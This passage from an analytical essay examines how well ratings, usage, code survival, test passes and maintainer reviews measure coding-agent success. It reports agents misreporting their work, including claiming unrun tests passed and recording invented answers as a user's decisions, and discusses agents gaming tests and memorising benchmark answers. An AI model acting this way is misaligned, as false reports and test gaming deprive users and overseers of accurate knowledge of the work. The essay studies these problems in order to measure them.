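The AI group was more satisfied and also did better work, so its satisfaction doesn't show that AI made people pleased with bad code. All 10 of the fully correct solutions came from that group (10 out of 62, against 0 out of 14 without AI). This result alone is weak evidence, because if AI had made no difference, there would still have been about an 11% chance of all 10 landing in the larger group. Results on the separate parts of the jobs are stronger evidence that the AI group did better. On the first part of the Java job, for example, 24 of the 31 people with AI got a correct result, against 1 of the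 6 without it.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the AI, because Wu and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random. They put those who had never or rarely programmed with AI into the group without it, so the groups may have differed in skill or attitude from the start, as the paper acknowledges. The smaller group also had only 14 people, so a few weak programmers could have shifted its averages a good deal.

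Results within the AI group are more relevant to whether users notice failures than the comparison between groups. Of the 32 members who finished every part of their job, only 10 had everything right. The other 22 had at least one mistake, though some may have known about it and run out of time. The paper reports average satisfaction for each group but doesn't compare people whose work was correct with people whose work wasn't, so it doesn't show whether satisfaction tracked success.

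The researchers chose jobs with clear outputs so that participants could see right away whether their code was correct. People with AI spent a smaller share of their recorded activity reading and a larger share running code than people without it. In the Python job, they often pasted in the assistant's code without trying to understand it, ran it, and moved on if it seemed to work. This is a sensible way to use 25 minutes, and it catches anything that crashes, but not a database query that runs without errors and returns the wrong customers.

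Some participants who noticed a problem blamed the wrong thing. One said that ChatGPT is always right, so a bad result must mean a badly written request. Another spent three minutes checking whether the laptop was broken. Others were more suspicious of ChatGPT. One looked up a link it gave on Google before trusting it, although the link was correct. Only 14 people gave interviews, so we can't tell how common either attitude was.

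A user who catches every error may still be a poor judge of which agent to use, because users normally see only one agent attempt each job. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, asked 16 users of coding agents to rank several agents, then showed them simulations of how three different agents would have handled the users' own past sessions. After reading these, 14 changed their ranking and 10 changed their first choice. The simulations may have misled some of them, so the new rankings weren't necessarily better. But users who changed their rankings this easily can't have had much evidence about the other agents to begin with.

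### When the agent reports on its own work

The participants in the 25-minute experiment ran the code themselves. A coding agent often runs the tests for the user and writes a summary. If users read only the summary, how often they notice failures depends largely on whether it is true, even though the task can still be checked.

The research organisation Transluce (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for untrue summaries in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from its own staff's use of agents and the rest from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions that also captures users pushing back on what agents did. Transluce says an agent is "overselling" when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. For example, the agent might report that the tests passed when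 it never ran them, or leave an error out of a positive summary.

Transluce used a model (Claude Opus 5) to compare each agent's claims with what its commands had returned. It counted a case as severe if the false claim was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. It then used a second model to challenge each severe verdict, and the researchers reviewed disagreements as they refined the method. They found severe overselling in about 155 sessions (1.8%).

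In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user before planning a piece of work, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent recorded a specific choice as the user's, and it saved the full list as the user's decisions. The user found out because they knew they hadn't answered the questions. Users would be less likely to notice a false report that a test suite ran, since they generally don't know whether it did.

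In a milder case, the agent listed a website's new menu link under "Verified working", though it couldn't get past the login page to see the menu. Transluce did not rate this as severe, partly because the user could check the claim by glancing at the screen.

At a rate of 1.8%, someone who ran one session every working day would encounter a severe case about every eleven weeks on average. But the detection rate depends on the share of *failures* that come with a false report, which could be a good deal higher. If agents failed in 10% of sessions (an invented number) and every severe case hid a failure, 18% of failures would come with a seriously misleading account. Some severe cases will have involved work that was untested but fine, which would lower that share.

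The 1.8% may also be an undercount. Transluce did not have access to the full projects and labelled a case severe only when the transcript alone could prove it. Its researchers also found an agent's omissions harder to catch than its false statements.

The rate probably also varies with the kind of work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also describes overselling. It was written by a heavy user of coding agents who often gives them very hard or hard-to-check tasks and lets them run unsupervised for long periods. The essay says this probably makes such problems both more common and more visible than in typical use. Whether or not training on user approval makes errors harder to see, a user who returns to a large project after several hours of unsupervised work may have little to go on except the agent's summary, which a user who checks a small edit straight away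 hardly needs.

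## How closely usage and ratings of coding agents match results

A company that makes a coding agent can see only what a user does after a failure, such as sending another message, giving a low rating, rejecting a suggestion or deleting the code, and not whether the user noticed the failure. Users do a lot of checking before some of these reactions and none before others, so some usage measures should track success more closely than others. The table lists the measures from weakest to strongest.

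| Measure | What it records | How it can rise without success | How it can fall although the work is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and hours | The user is still working with the agent | The agent keeps failing and the user keeps correcting it | The agent finishes at the first attempt |
| Satisfaction ratings | The user's opinion just after the work | The result looks right, or the user likes the agent's manner | The user blames the agent for someone else's bug |
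| Accepted suggestions | The user pressed a key to insert the code | The user accepts out of habit, or wants a draft to edit | The user had already decided what to type |
| Code survival | The user saved the code in the project | The user saves it without reading it | The user wanted the code only for a quick experiment |
| Merged changes | Somebody let the code into the shared version | The reviewer only glances at it | The project has no use for the change |

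This order reflects how much opportunity people have had to check the work, but they don't always check it. Someone who works alone can merge a pull request seconds after the agent opens it, and then we learn no more from the merge than we did from the commit.

### Messages, hours and market share

Users often send more messages when an agent fails, so a count of messages or hours can favour the worse agent.

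*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money and time coding agents used for each 100 lines of code that programmers saved. The median cost was $2.71 in vibe coding sessions, compared with $0.92 in sessions where the user and the agent both wrote code. Vibe coding also took longer, at 10.7 minutes per 100 lines against 5.5. A company that judged its agent by spending or hours would therefore count the same 100 lines as a bigger success when they came from vibe coding. The gap in time is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because they leave out the time users spend writing code outside a session.

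Market share has the same weakness, though people often cite it as a measure of what users prefer. *State of AI* (2026) sorts billions of requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Anthropic's models handled the largest share of the programming requests, followed by OpenAI's and Google's. Programmers may have settled on the models that solve most of their problems, but a company can also gain share through lower prices or because a popular tool uses its model by default. Failed attempts can also raise a model's share, since a failed request followed by a second one counts twice.

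Downloads are just as hard to interpret. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants*, counted 1,085 AI add-ons for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, and found that the ten most popular had 86% of the installations. This could be because users had found the best tools or because they had installed the ones they had heard of.

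Better evidence would come from following individual developers as they change models and checking whether the new model solves more of their tasks, which none of these three studies does.

### Ratings and what users do with the code

Unlike usage, a rating is a user's explicit judgment of the agent. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on a website where about 15,000 people used it in more than 36,000 sessions. Whenever the agent finished a stretch of work, the chat window prompted the user to rate it from one to five stars. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating (1,747 in all), and the average was 4.07.

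Ratings were slightly higher in sessions that included a commit (correlation 0.101) and in sessions that included a push, which uploads commits to the project's online copy (correlation 0.117). Both correlations are weak, since 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Whether a session included a push accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in ratings.

The link between ratings and real success could be stronger than this, because pushing code is a poor measure of success. People push half-finished code to continue working on another computer, and someone who only wanted an explanation has nothing to push. But Chen and colleagues didn't test the code, so their data can't show how much stronger the link might be.

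The researchers read 20 sessions with low ratings and found concrete problems in them. Tests failed repeatedly, software that the program needed was missing, or a server didn't respond, and users grew more frustrated as they spent several turns trying to recover. In this small sample, then, low ratings often had a real cause. The researchers report no similar review of sessions with high ratings, which would be needed to find failures that users missed.

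The people who rate may also differ from those who don't. Chen and colleagues found that rated sessions contained more user messages than unrated ones but were similar on the other features they measured. In a sample of 361 reviews of AI add-ons, Lyu and colleagues found that novices were more positive than experienced developers. Novices may benefit more from these tools, but they are also less likely to notice a mistake, and either would raise their ratings.

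### Two comparisons between models

Chen and colleagues also ran two A/B tests that randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two models. The first compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. The second compared Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5. All three models are from 2025 and no longer lead the field, so the results are useful mainly for showing whether different measures agree.

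| Among rated sessions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 → GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average rating | about 6% higher | about 8% lower |
| Sessions with a push | 50% → 48% | 61% → 45% |
| User messages per session | 15.8 → 16.4 | 19.2 → 13.5 |
| Sessions with signs of unfinished work | 48% → 50% | 46% → 35% |

In the first test, users rated the newer model higher but pushed code about equally often with both. In the second, users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher than GPT-5 and pushed code more often with it, but GPT-5 showed fewer signs of unfinished work. GPT-5 also did better on the other six kinds of failure the researchers looked for, though most of those differences could be due to chance.

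The failure counts depend partly on how much users wrote, because a language model produced them by reading users' messages. A user who gave up early left fewer complaints to count. Users sent fewer messages to GPT-5, so its lower failure counts could mean that it failed less or that its users gave up sooner.

Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation, and take the shorter GPT-5 sessions as a sign that users stopped engaging. They also treat extra messages as a sign of better engagement in another experiment, where the agent displayed its plan. But in the 20 low-rated sessions, they treat many messages as a sign of friction. Each interpretation is plausible for its own sessions, but a message count can't confirm the ratings, because we need the ratings to decide whether more messages are good or bad.

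The figures in the table also change when the model stays the same. In the first test, 48% of Claude Sonnet 4 sessions included a push, compared with 61% in the second. That 13-point change is nearly as large as the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The two tests ran at different times, so the users, their projects or OpenHands itself may have changed. A company that compares this month's figures with last month's, without assigning models at random, could easily mistake such a change for an improvement in its agent.

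### When users and benchmarks disagree

Chen and colleagues compared users' preferences with test results by sorting the rated sessions into seven types of task and pairing each type with a similar benchmark. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven task types. The largest disagreement was over writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

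Chen and colleagues describe users' preferences and benchmark results as negatively correlated, but this claim is weakly supported. They report the correlation as −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text. Recalculating it from the seven pairs of numbers in the table gives about +0.30, or about −0.35 if we leave out one task type, the repair of failing automatic tests. Some task types also had as few as 35 ratings in a group. With so little data, we can't tell whether the correlation is positive or negative, only that users' preferences and the benchmarks often differed.

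Users may have had good reasons to disagree with the benchmarks. A benchmark usually gives the agent complete instructions and then tests the code, while a real user may want more than code that works. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scores working code and the user's other needs separately. It simulates users with particular needs, such as a student who wants the repair explained or a shop owner who can't install software. The agent passes a task only if its code works and it meets the user's requirements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 48 of 100 tasks.

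Real users would probably hit this problem less often than that score suggests, because Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that a reference agent could solve in their original form but failed once the simulated user's requirements were added. They also say that human satisfaction needs separate validation. Still, someone could understandably prefer the agent with the lower test score. If the shop owner can't install software, for example, she can't use a correct program that has to be installed.

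OpenHands users may therefore have preferred Claude Sonnet 4 because it worked better for them in ways the benchmarks don't measure, or because they liked its conversational style, and star ratings don't show which reason applied.

### Failures that users notice and forgive

Ratings also don't always reflect failures that the user has plainly seen. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025), 16 students and professional developers each did three programming tasks using either GitHub Copilot or GPT-Engineer, an early tool. They rated the resulting code on a scale of one to five, giving it an average of 2.8, and explained their ratings.

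The researchers then compared each kind of comment with the ratings. When participants said that the code met their requirements, they tended to rate it higher. The correlation is 0.45 in the paper's text and 0.34 in its table. But saying that the code failed to meet a requirement had almost no correlation with the rating (−0.02).

Part of the explanation may be that participants blamed themselves. In five of the seven tasks where they mentioned how detailed their request was, they thought it had been too vague and forgave the missing features. This is the problem of misplaced blame again, but the detection rate doesn't help here because the users had already noticed the failure.

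With only 48 ratings, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. GPT-Engineer ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far weaker model than current ones. People who expect little from a tool may forgive more, so users of today's agents might rate them more harshly. A missing feature might also have lowered ratings more if fewer programs had had other faults.

### Accepted suggestions

Before agents could carry out whole tasks, most coding assistants suggested the next few lines of code, which the programmer could accept by pressing a key. The acceptance rate became a natural way to judge these tools because companies could record it automatically.

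An early study by Ziegler and colleagues, cited by Lyu and colleagues, linked usage measures for GitHub Copilot to how productive programmers said they were. But a programmer who likes a tool may both accept its suggestions and say that it makes her productive, so the link doesn't show that she got more done. Wang and colleagues note that Copilot Arena, a 2025 project, collected programmers' preferences during their actual work. This avoids the artificial tasks of a benchmark, but it still measures preferences, which programmers may form before running the code.

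More recent evidence suggests that whether a suggestion is accepted depends a lot on the programmer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted many before, or if acceptance was already common in the project. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the code above it made no clear difference.

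Jiang and colleagues then trained a model to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the model was right 92% of the time. It used 12 pieces of information about the developer's history, the project's history and the version of the coding software, and none about the suggestion.

This means a company can't safely compare two assistants by their acceptance rates if different people use them, because the assistant with the higher rate may simply have users who accept more. Developers may still have considered quality, but the researchers had no measure of whether a suggestion was correct. Someone with a high acceptance rate may work in a programming language that the assistant handles well, in which case their past acceptances partly reflect good suggestions.

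Acceptance was lower in newer versions of the coding software. The company said this was because the assistant's model had learned from older code and became less useful as that software and the code libraries around it changed. If so, this result is more encouraging, because acceptance reflected a real decline in quality. The researchers couldn't check this explanation because the company didn't share which version of the model each developer had.

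### Code that users keep

Keeping code in the project is a stronger sign of success than accepting a suggestion, because the user has usually had time to run the code. Baumann and colleagues measured this in almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The 589 users had installed a tool that records their coding agent sessions and links them to commits, made by the company Entire. These figures come from the September 2026 version of the data.

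The researchers could clearly match 48% of sessions to a commit. For each of these, they replayed the agent's edits in order, marked every line the agent had written, and checked whether it appeared in the saved project. They found that 59.4% of the lines did, but the rest include lines that the agent later replaced itself. Users kept 65.4% of the lines that were still there when the agent finished. The second figure is closer to the user's judgment, because it doesn't treat the agent's revisions of its own work as failures.

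Users deleted most of the rest, about 30% of everything the agents wrote. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether users had moved the code elsewhere or rewritten it in their own style. In 92 of them, nothing like the deleted code appeared in the commit. Some of it may have been code that users needed only once, such as a quick test.

In the April 2026 version of the data, 44.3% of agent-written code survived, a rise of 15 points in five months. Agents may have improved greatly in that time, but the sample also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The push rate for a single model changed by 13 points between two tests of OpenHands, so a change in the sample could plausibly account for much of the rise in survival.

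The figures also leave out the worst failures. If a user abandons everything the agent did and commits nothing, Entire's tool saves no record of the session. If such sessions contained a fifth of all the code that agents wrote (an invented figure), the true survival rate would be about 48%, not 59%. The missing sessions could also reverse a comparison between two agents. An agent that writes half-usable code gets a lower score because users keep some lines and delete the rest, while an agent whose code is completely unusable may have its failures left out of the data.

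### How often users object

Baumann and colleagues found that users in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions pushed back or interrupted the agent on about half of their prompts (50.2%). Mostly, they pushed back after the agent had finished its turn, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. In one session, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it still didn't work.

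Not all of these objections were responses to failures, because the researchers also counted it as a correction when a user changed her mind about what she wanted. They used a small language model to sort the prompts, and its labels for pushback matched the human answer in 79 of 100 test cases. So "about half" is a rough figure. Even so, it is very different from what Potts and Sudhof found with ChatGPT, where users did not object in most failed conversations.

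Users pushed back most often, on 74% of prompts, in work on the visible parts of websites and apps and in another group of tasks that came mostly from Entire's own project. This fits the idea that users object more when they can see the result. Visible work may also involve more matters of taste, which would lead to more objections without more failures.

User corrections affect how code survival should be interpreted. If a user rejects three attempts and commits the fourth, the committed code is the result of both her work and the agent's. Another user might have committed the first attempt. The same agent could therefore have a lower survival rate with demanding users than with careless ones, even if the code that ends up in the project is better.

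### Better code or less scrutiny

Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in vibe coding sessions, where the agent wrote almost all the code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the user and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean the agent's code suited the task better or that users examined it less closely.

Their security figures give some reason to suspect the second. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on the project before and after each commit. The table shows new and resolved warnings per 1,000 added lines.

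| Who wrote the code | New security warnings | Resolved security warnings |
|---|---|---|
| User only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| User and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent almost entirely (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe coding had the highest survival rate and also the highest rate of new warnings, about three times that of joint work. So a higher survival rate did not go with more secure code, which we would expect if security is a credence quality, one that users can't easily judge even after using the code.

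The size of the gap is uncertain because a warning isn't a confirmed weakness, and a third of the warnings came from one rule about how projects refer to outside tools in their automatic checks. People may also choose vibe coding for kinds of programs that trigger more warnings.

Across all the code, the rate was 0.13 new warnings per 1,000 lines, barely above the rate for users alone. If that is an average over all added lines, vibe coding supplied at most about 6% of them, although it made up 41% of sessions. Some of the "user only" lines may be data files or copied libraries that nobody typed, which would make human programmers look safer than they are. This may affect the comparison between vibe coding and joint work less.

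Security warnings also don't show whether vibe-coded programs do what their users want. To find out whether higher survival means better code, someone would have to run independent tests on both the code users kept and the code they deleted.

Baumann and colleagues had a language model score each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. But they told the model to treat commits as a strong positive sign and to look for signs that the user was satisfied, so its scores can't serve as an independent check on code survival. Anthropic's "verified success" measure has a milder version of this problem, since a matching commit alone counts as hard evidence.

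A merged pull request could be stronger evidence than a commit because it may involve a second person who didn't watch the agent work and has no attachment to the result. Project maintainers sometimes reject changes that pass every test. SWE-chat tracks code only up to the commit, so it can't show how many of the surviving lines another person would have accepted.

### Can weak signals still rank products?

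Usage data can be useful even when it correlates only weakly with results in single sessions. A company that wants to know which of two agents is better can average over many sessions, which largely cancels out the random variation in each one.

The OpenHands figures allow an estimate of how many sessions this takes. If we roughly assume that half of all sessions include a push and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, a correlation of 0.117 means that sessions with a push get about 0.28 stars more on average. If one agent's sessions led to a push 20 percentage points more often than another's, its average rating would be only about 0.06 stars higher. A company would need about 7,000 ratings of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If users rate 5% of sessions, that requires about 140,000 sessions with each agent, which is far more than Chen and colleagues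 had but feasible for a large company.

Their first A/B test gives this favourable view some support. Users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to its predecessor on all seven types of task, and it scored higher on four of the seven benchmarks and tied on one. The sizes of the preference and benchmark differences also matched fairly well, with a reported correlation of 0.66, though this again rests on only seven pairs.

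But averaging doesn't remove the effect of a consistent preference for one agent's manner, and the second A/B test shows how large that effect could be. GPT-5's sessions were 16 percentage points less likely to include a push, which on the assumptions above would lower its average rating by less than 0.05 stars. The actual gap was about 8%, or roughly 0.3 stars. Most of the gap must have come from something that pushes don't measure, which could be better work that never led to a push or a more agreeable manner.

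Statistical methods can make estimates from user ratings more precise, but the estimates still measure how satisfied users were. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the rated sessions to predict how users would have rated the unrated ones, then combined its predictions with the real ratings. In their comparisons, this reduced the uncertainty about the difference between two agents by almost 40% on average.

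Usage and ratings seem to me to give some evidence of quality, but having a lot of data isn't enough. Random assignment matters more than the choice of measure, because differences between users and between months can be as large as differences between agents. With random assignment, a clear gap between agents in how much of their code users keep is reasonable evidence about the kinds of success users can see. A gap in ratings is weaker evidence, and I would want some check that it isn't due to the agents' manner.

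A company already running an A/B test of two coding agents could check its ratings using only a few hundred sessions from each, including highly rated and abandoned ones. People who don't know which agent did the work would test the results. If the agent with the higher ratings also solved more of the tasks, the company would have some reason to trust its ratings the next time it compared two similar agents.

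## When the tests pass but the problem is not solved

Testing an agent's work is a better check than asking whether the user liked it, but a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. Suppose the shop owner's agent writes this short function (a named piece of a program that does one job) to remove repeated entries from her customer list, where each entry is a name and an address:

```python
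def remove_duplicates(customers):
    kept = []
    addresses = []
    for name, address in customers:
        if address not in addresses:
            addresses.append(address)
            kept.append((name, address))
    return kept
```

The function goes through the list one entry at a time and keeps an entry only if its address hasn't come up before. The agent runs three tests:

| List going in | Correct result |
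|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz, 4 Mill Lane, entered twice | Ana once |
| Ana Ruiz, 4 Mill Lane, and Tom Reed, 9 High Street | Both |
| An empty list | An empty list |

The function passes all three tests. But if Ana and Luis Ruiz both live at 4 Mill Lane, it keeps Ana and deletes Luis. A correct version would skip an entry only when both the name and the address match an earlier one. A fourth test with a married couple would have exposed the mistake.

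Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Here it is 100%, because a list with one repeated entry makes every line run. But the tests miss one of the user's needs. The shop owner needs to keep both members of a couple, and no test includes a couple. Software can't count gaps like this automatically when nobody has written the needs down.

### Four ways to pass and still be wrong

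Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. The tests may leave out a case, the agent may have misread the request, the change may have broken something outside the tested area, or the agent may have written the code to satisfy the tests instead of the user's need.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for code that passes the tests without solving the problem. They used results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an agent gets a real bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. At least one fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that existing features still work.

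The researchers tested 877 passing patches from three agents that are now well out of date. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug, so the researchers first ran all of each project's tests. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' own fix, and found such tests for 29.6% of the patches.

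A patch that behaves differently isn't always wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 definitely wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

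Six of the 22 wrong patches were partial fixes that missed some cases. One was meant to fix a crash in the machine-learning library scikit-learn that occurred when a user set a certain option to a fraction between 0 and 1. The patch made some fractions work but not others, so a user who tried a working one would have thought the bug was gone. Security holes often go unnoticed for the same reason.

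Sometimes the tests leave out the main thing the user wanted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes that coding agents made to speed up slow programs. Only 11% included a test or benchmark of speed, and 63% changed no tests. Several of the added tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that anything had improved. The study found no association between the kind of test and whether the project accepted the change. Some developers probably timed the program without saving a test, but we can't infer that from a merge alone.

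A misread request is harder to catch when the agent writes the tests as well as the code. Perhaps the shop owner wanted the script to mark possible duplicates for her to review, but the agent thought she wanted them deleted. Its tests will then confirm that the script deletes them. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a large software framework, has this weakness because the agent writes some of the tests for its own features. According to the paper, a pass shows only that the code and the tests agree and that the existing features still work in the cases tested. Mathematicians have a similar problem when a proof checker accepts a proof of a formal statement that isn't quite the theorem they meant.

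Many requests are too vague to tell whether the agent misread them, so Wang and colleagues could not decide about 51 patches. One of these was meant to fix a crash that happened when a user tried to save a certain kind of chart. The agent's patch prevented the crash by leaving out one component, which was then missing when the user reopened the chart. The developers' fix kept the component available. It was unclear from the bug report whether anyone needed the component, but an agent working for a real user could have asked.

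Damage outside the tested area was the most common error, accounting for 11 of the 22 wrong patches. SymPy, a mathematics library, should reject points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The agent's patch switched off the check in that mode, which fixed the reported bug but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. Running a project's full test suite reveals some of this damage, but it would have caught only half of the 22 wrong patches.

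The agents couldn't see the tests, so probably few of these errors came from writing code just to pass them. An agent that could see the shop owner's three tests might write a function that gives the right answer for those three lists but does nothing useful with any other list.

### How much a pass tells us

The share of passing attempts that are real solutions depends on how often unsolved attempts pass as well as how often solved ones do. Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts and solves the problem in half of them. If 95% of the solved attempts and 30% of the unsolved ones pass the tests, there are 95 + 30 = 125 passes, and 95 of them (76%) are real solutions.

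Now suppose training makes the agent better at passing tests but no better at solving problems, so 90% of the unsolved attempts pass. Of the 185 attempts that pass, only 51% are real solutions. A pass is now almost useless as evidence, since half of all attempts, passing or not, are real solutions.

In general, if the agent solves a share s of the problems, a is the share of solved attempts that pass, and b is the share of unsolved attempts that pass, then:

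share of passes that are solved = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

| Illustrative assumption | Attempts that pass | Passes that are solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% solved, 30% of unsolved attempts pass | 62.5% | 76% |
| 50% solved, 90% of unsolved attempts pass | 92.5% | 51% |
| 20% solved, 30% of unsolved attempts pass | 43% | 44% |

The pass rate rises from 62.5% to 92.5%, but the agent solves no more problems than before, so somebody who watched only the pass rate would wrongly think it had improved greatly. The last row shows that a pass is also weaker evidence of a correct solution on harder tasks, because more of the attempts are wrong and so a larger share of the passes come from wrong attempts.

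For a user who relies entirely on the tests, the detection rate is the share of unsolved attempts that fail them. This rate falls from 70% to 10% when agents learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, so good and bad agents become much harder to tell apart.

If 11% of passing patches were wrong, as estimated, then about 89% were right, which is better than any row of the table. So for those agents, which couldn't see the tests, a pass was fairly good evidence that the code behaved correctly.

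### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A project may need more from a patch than correct behaviour, and its maintainers decide what goes in. METR (March 2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers knew that some of the pull requests they saw came from people, but not which ones. They said whether they would accept each one or request changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection.

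Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with what they decided years ago. METR therefore also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR treats 68% as a full score, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. On average across the models, the maintainers' score was about 24 percentage points lower than the test score.

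Maintainers rejected patches for failing to fix the bug, breaking other code, or being of poor quality, for instance too long or against the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that a meaningful share of the rejections were for basic functional errors. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed more of the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the extra passing patches for poor quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the recent Anthropic models.

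Because some of the objections were about quality, the study doesn't show that half of the passing patches failed to solve the problem. Its result is therefore compatible with the estimate that 11% behaved wrongly, although the two studies used different agents. The shop owner might be happy with a script that a maintainer would reject as badly organised. The same tests can cover most of what matters to someone who needs a script once, but little of what matters to someone who has to maintain it for ten years.

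But small objections don't seem to explain the whole gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' patches met it only about half as often as they passed the tests.

METR also expressed the difference as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large gap between them robust.

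The agents made one attempt each and could not revise their work after a review, while human developers usually can. METR says feedback or better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The review also differed from a normal one because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious, and because METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The five models date from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

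A smaller study suggests that code can pass tests of its behaviour and still not be ready to merge. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR staff then read 15 of the attempts closely, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly.

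METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks. Four attempts are far too few to estimate how often each problem occurs, and both projects have unusually strict standards. But a project with hundreds of contributors needs documentation and tests, and a test of whether the function works can't check them.

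Evidence on newer models is harder to compare. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post by a software vendor, describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. More than 20 maintainers helped set its standards for what they would merge. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest group of tasks but met the standards on only 13.4% of them. Cognition's figure is for especially hard tasks, so it doesn't mean that models have got worse since 2025.

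### When tests reject correct work

Tests can also fail code that solves the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

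In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but nothing in the bug report suggested that name. A correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered all three bugs that the developers had fixed at once.

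OpenAI audited only problems its model often failed, where bad tests are most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% applies only to those. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. METR's maintainers found less of this error. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. Both results could be right, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, and 27 problems is a small sample.

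Unfair tests can favour a model that has memorised the answer over one that can work it out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included information about the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so they were evidently in the training data.

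OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An AI-assisted review with human judges had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers had found 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall.

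Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were vague or misleading. Others had low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review, which suggests people were better at noticing what the tests left out.

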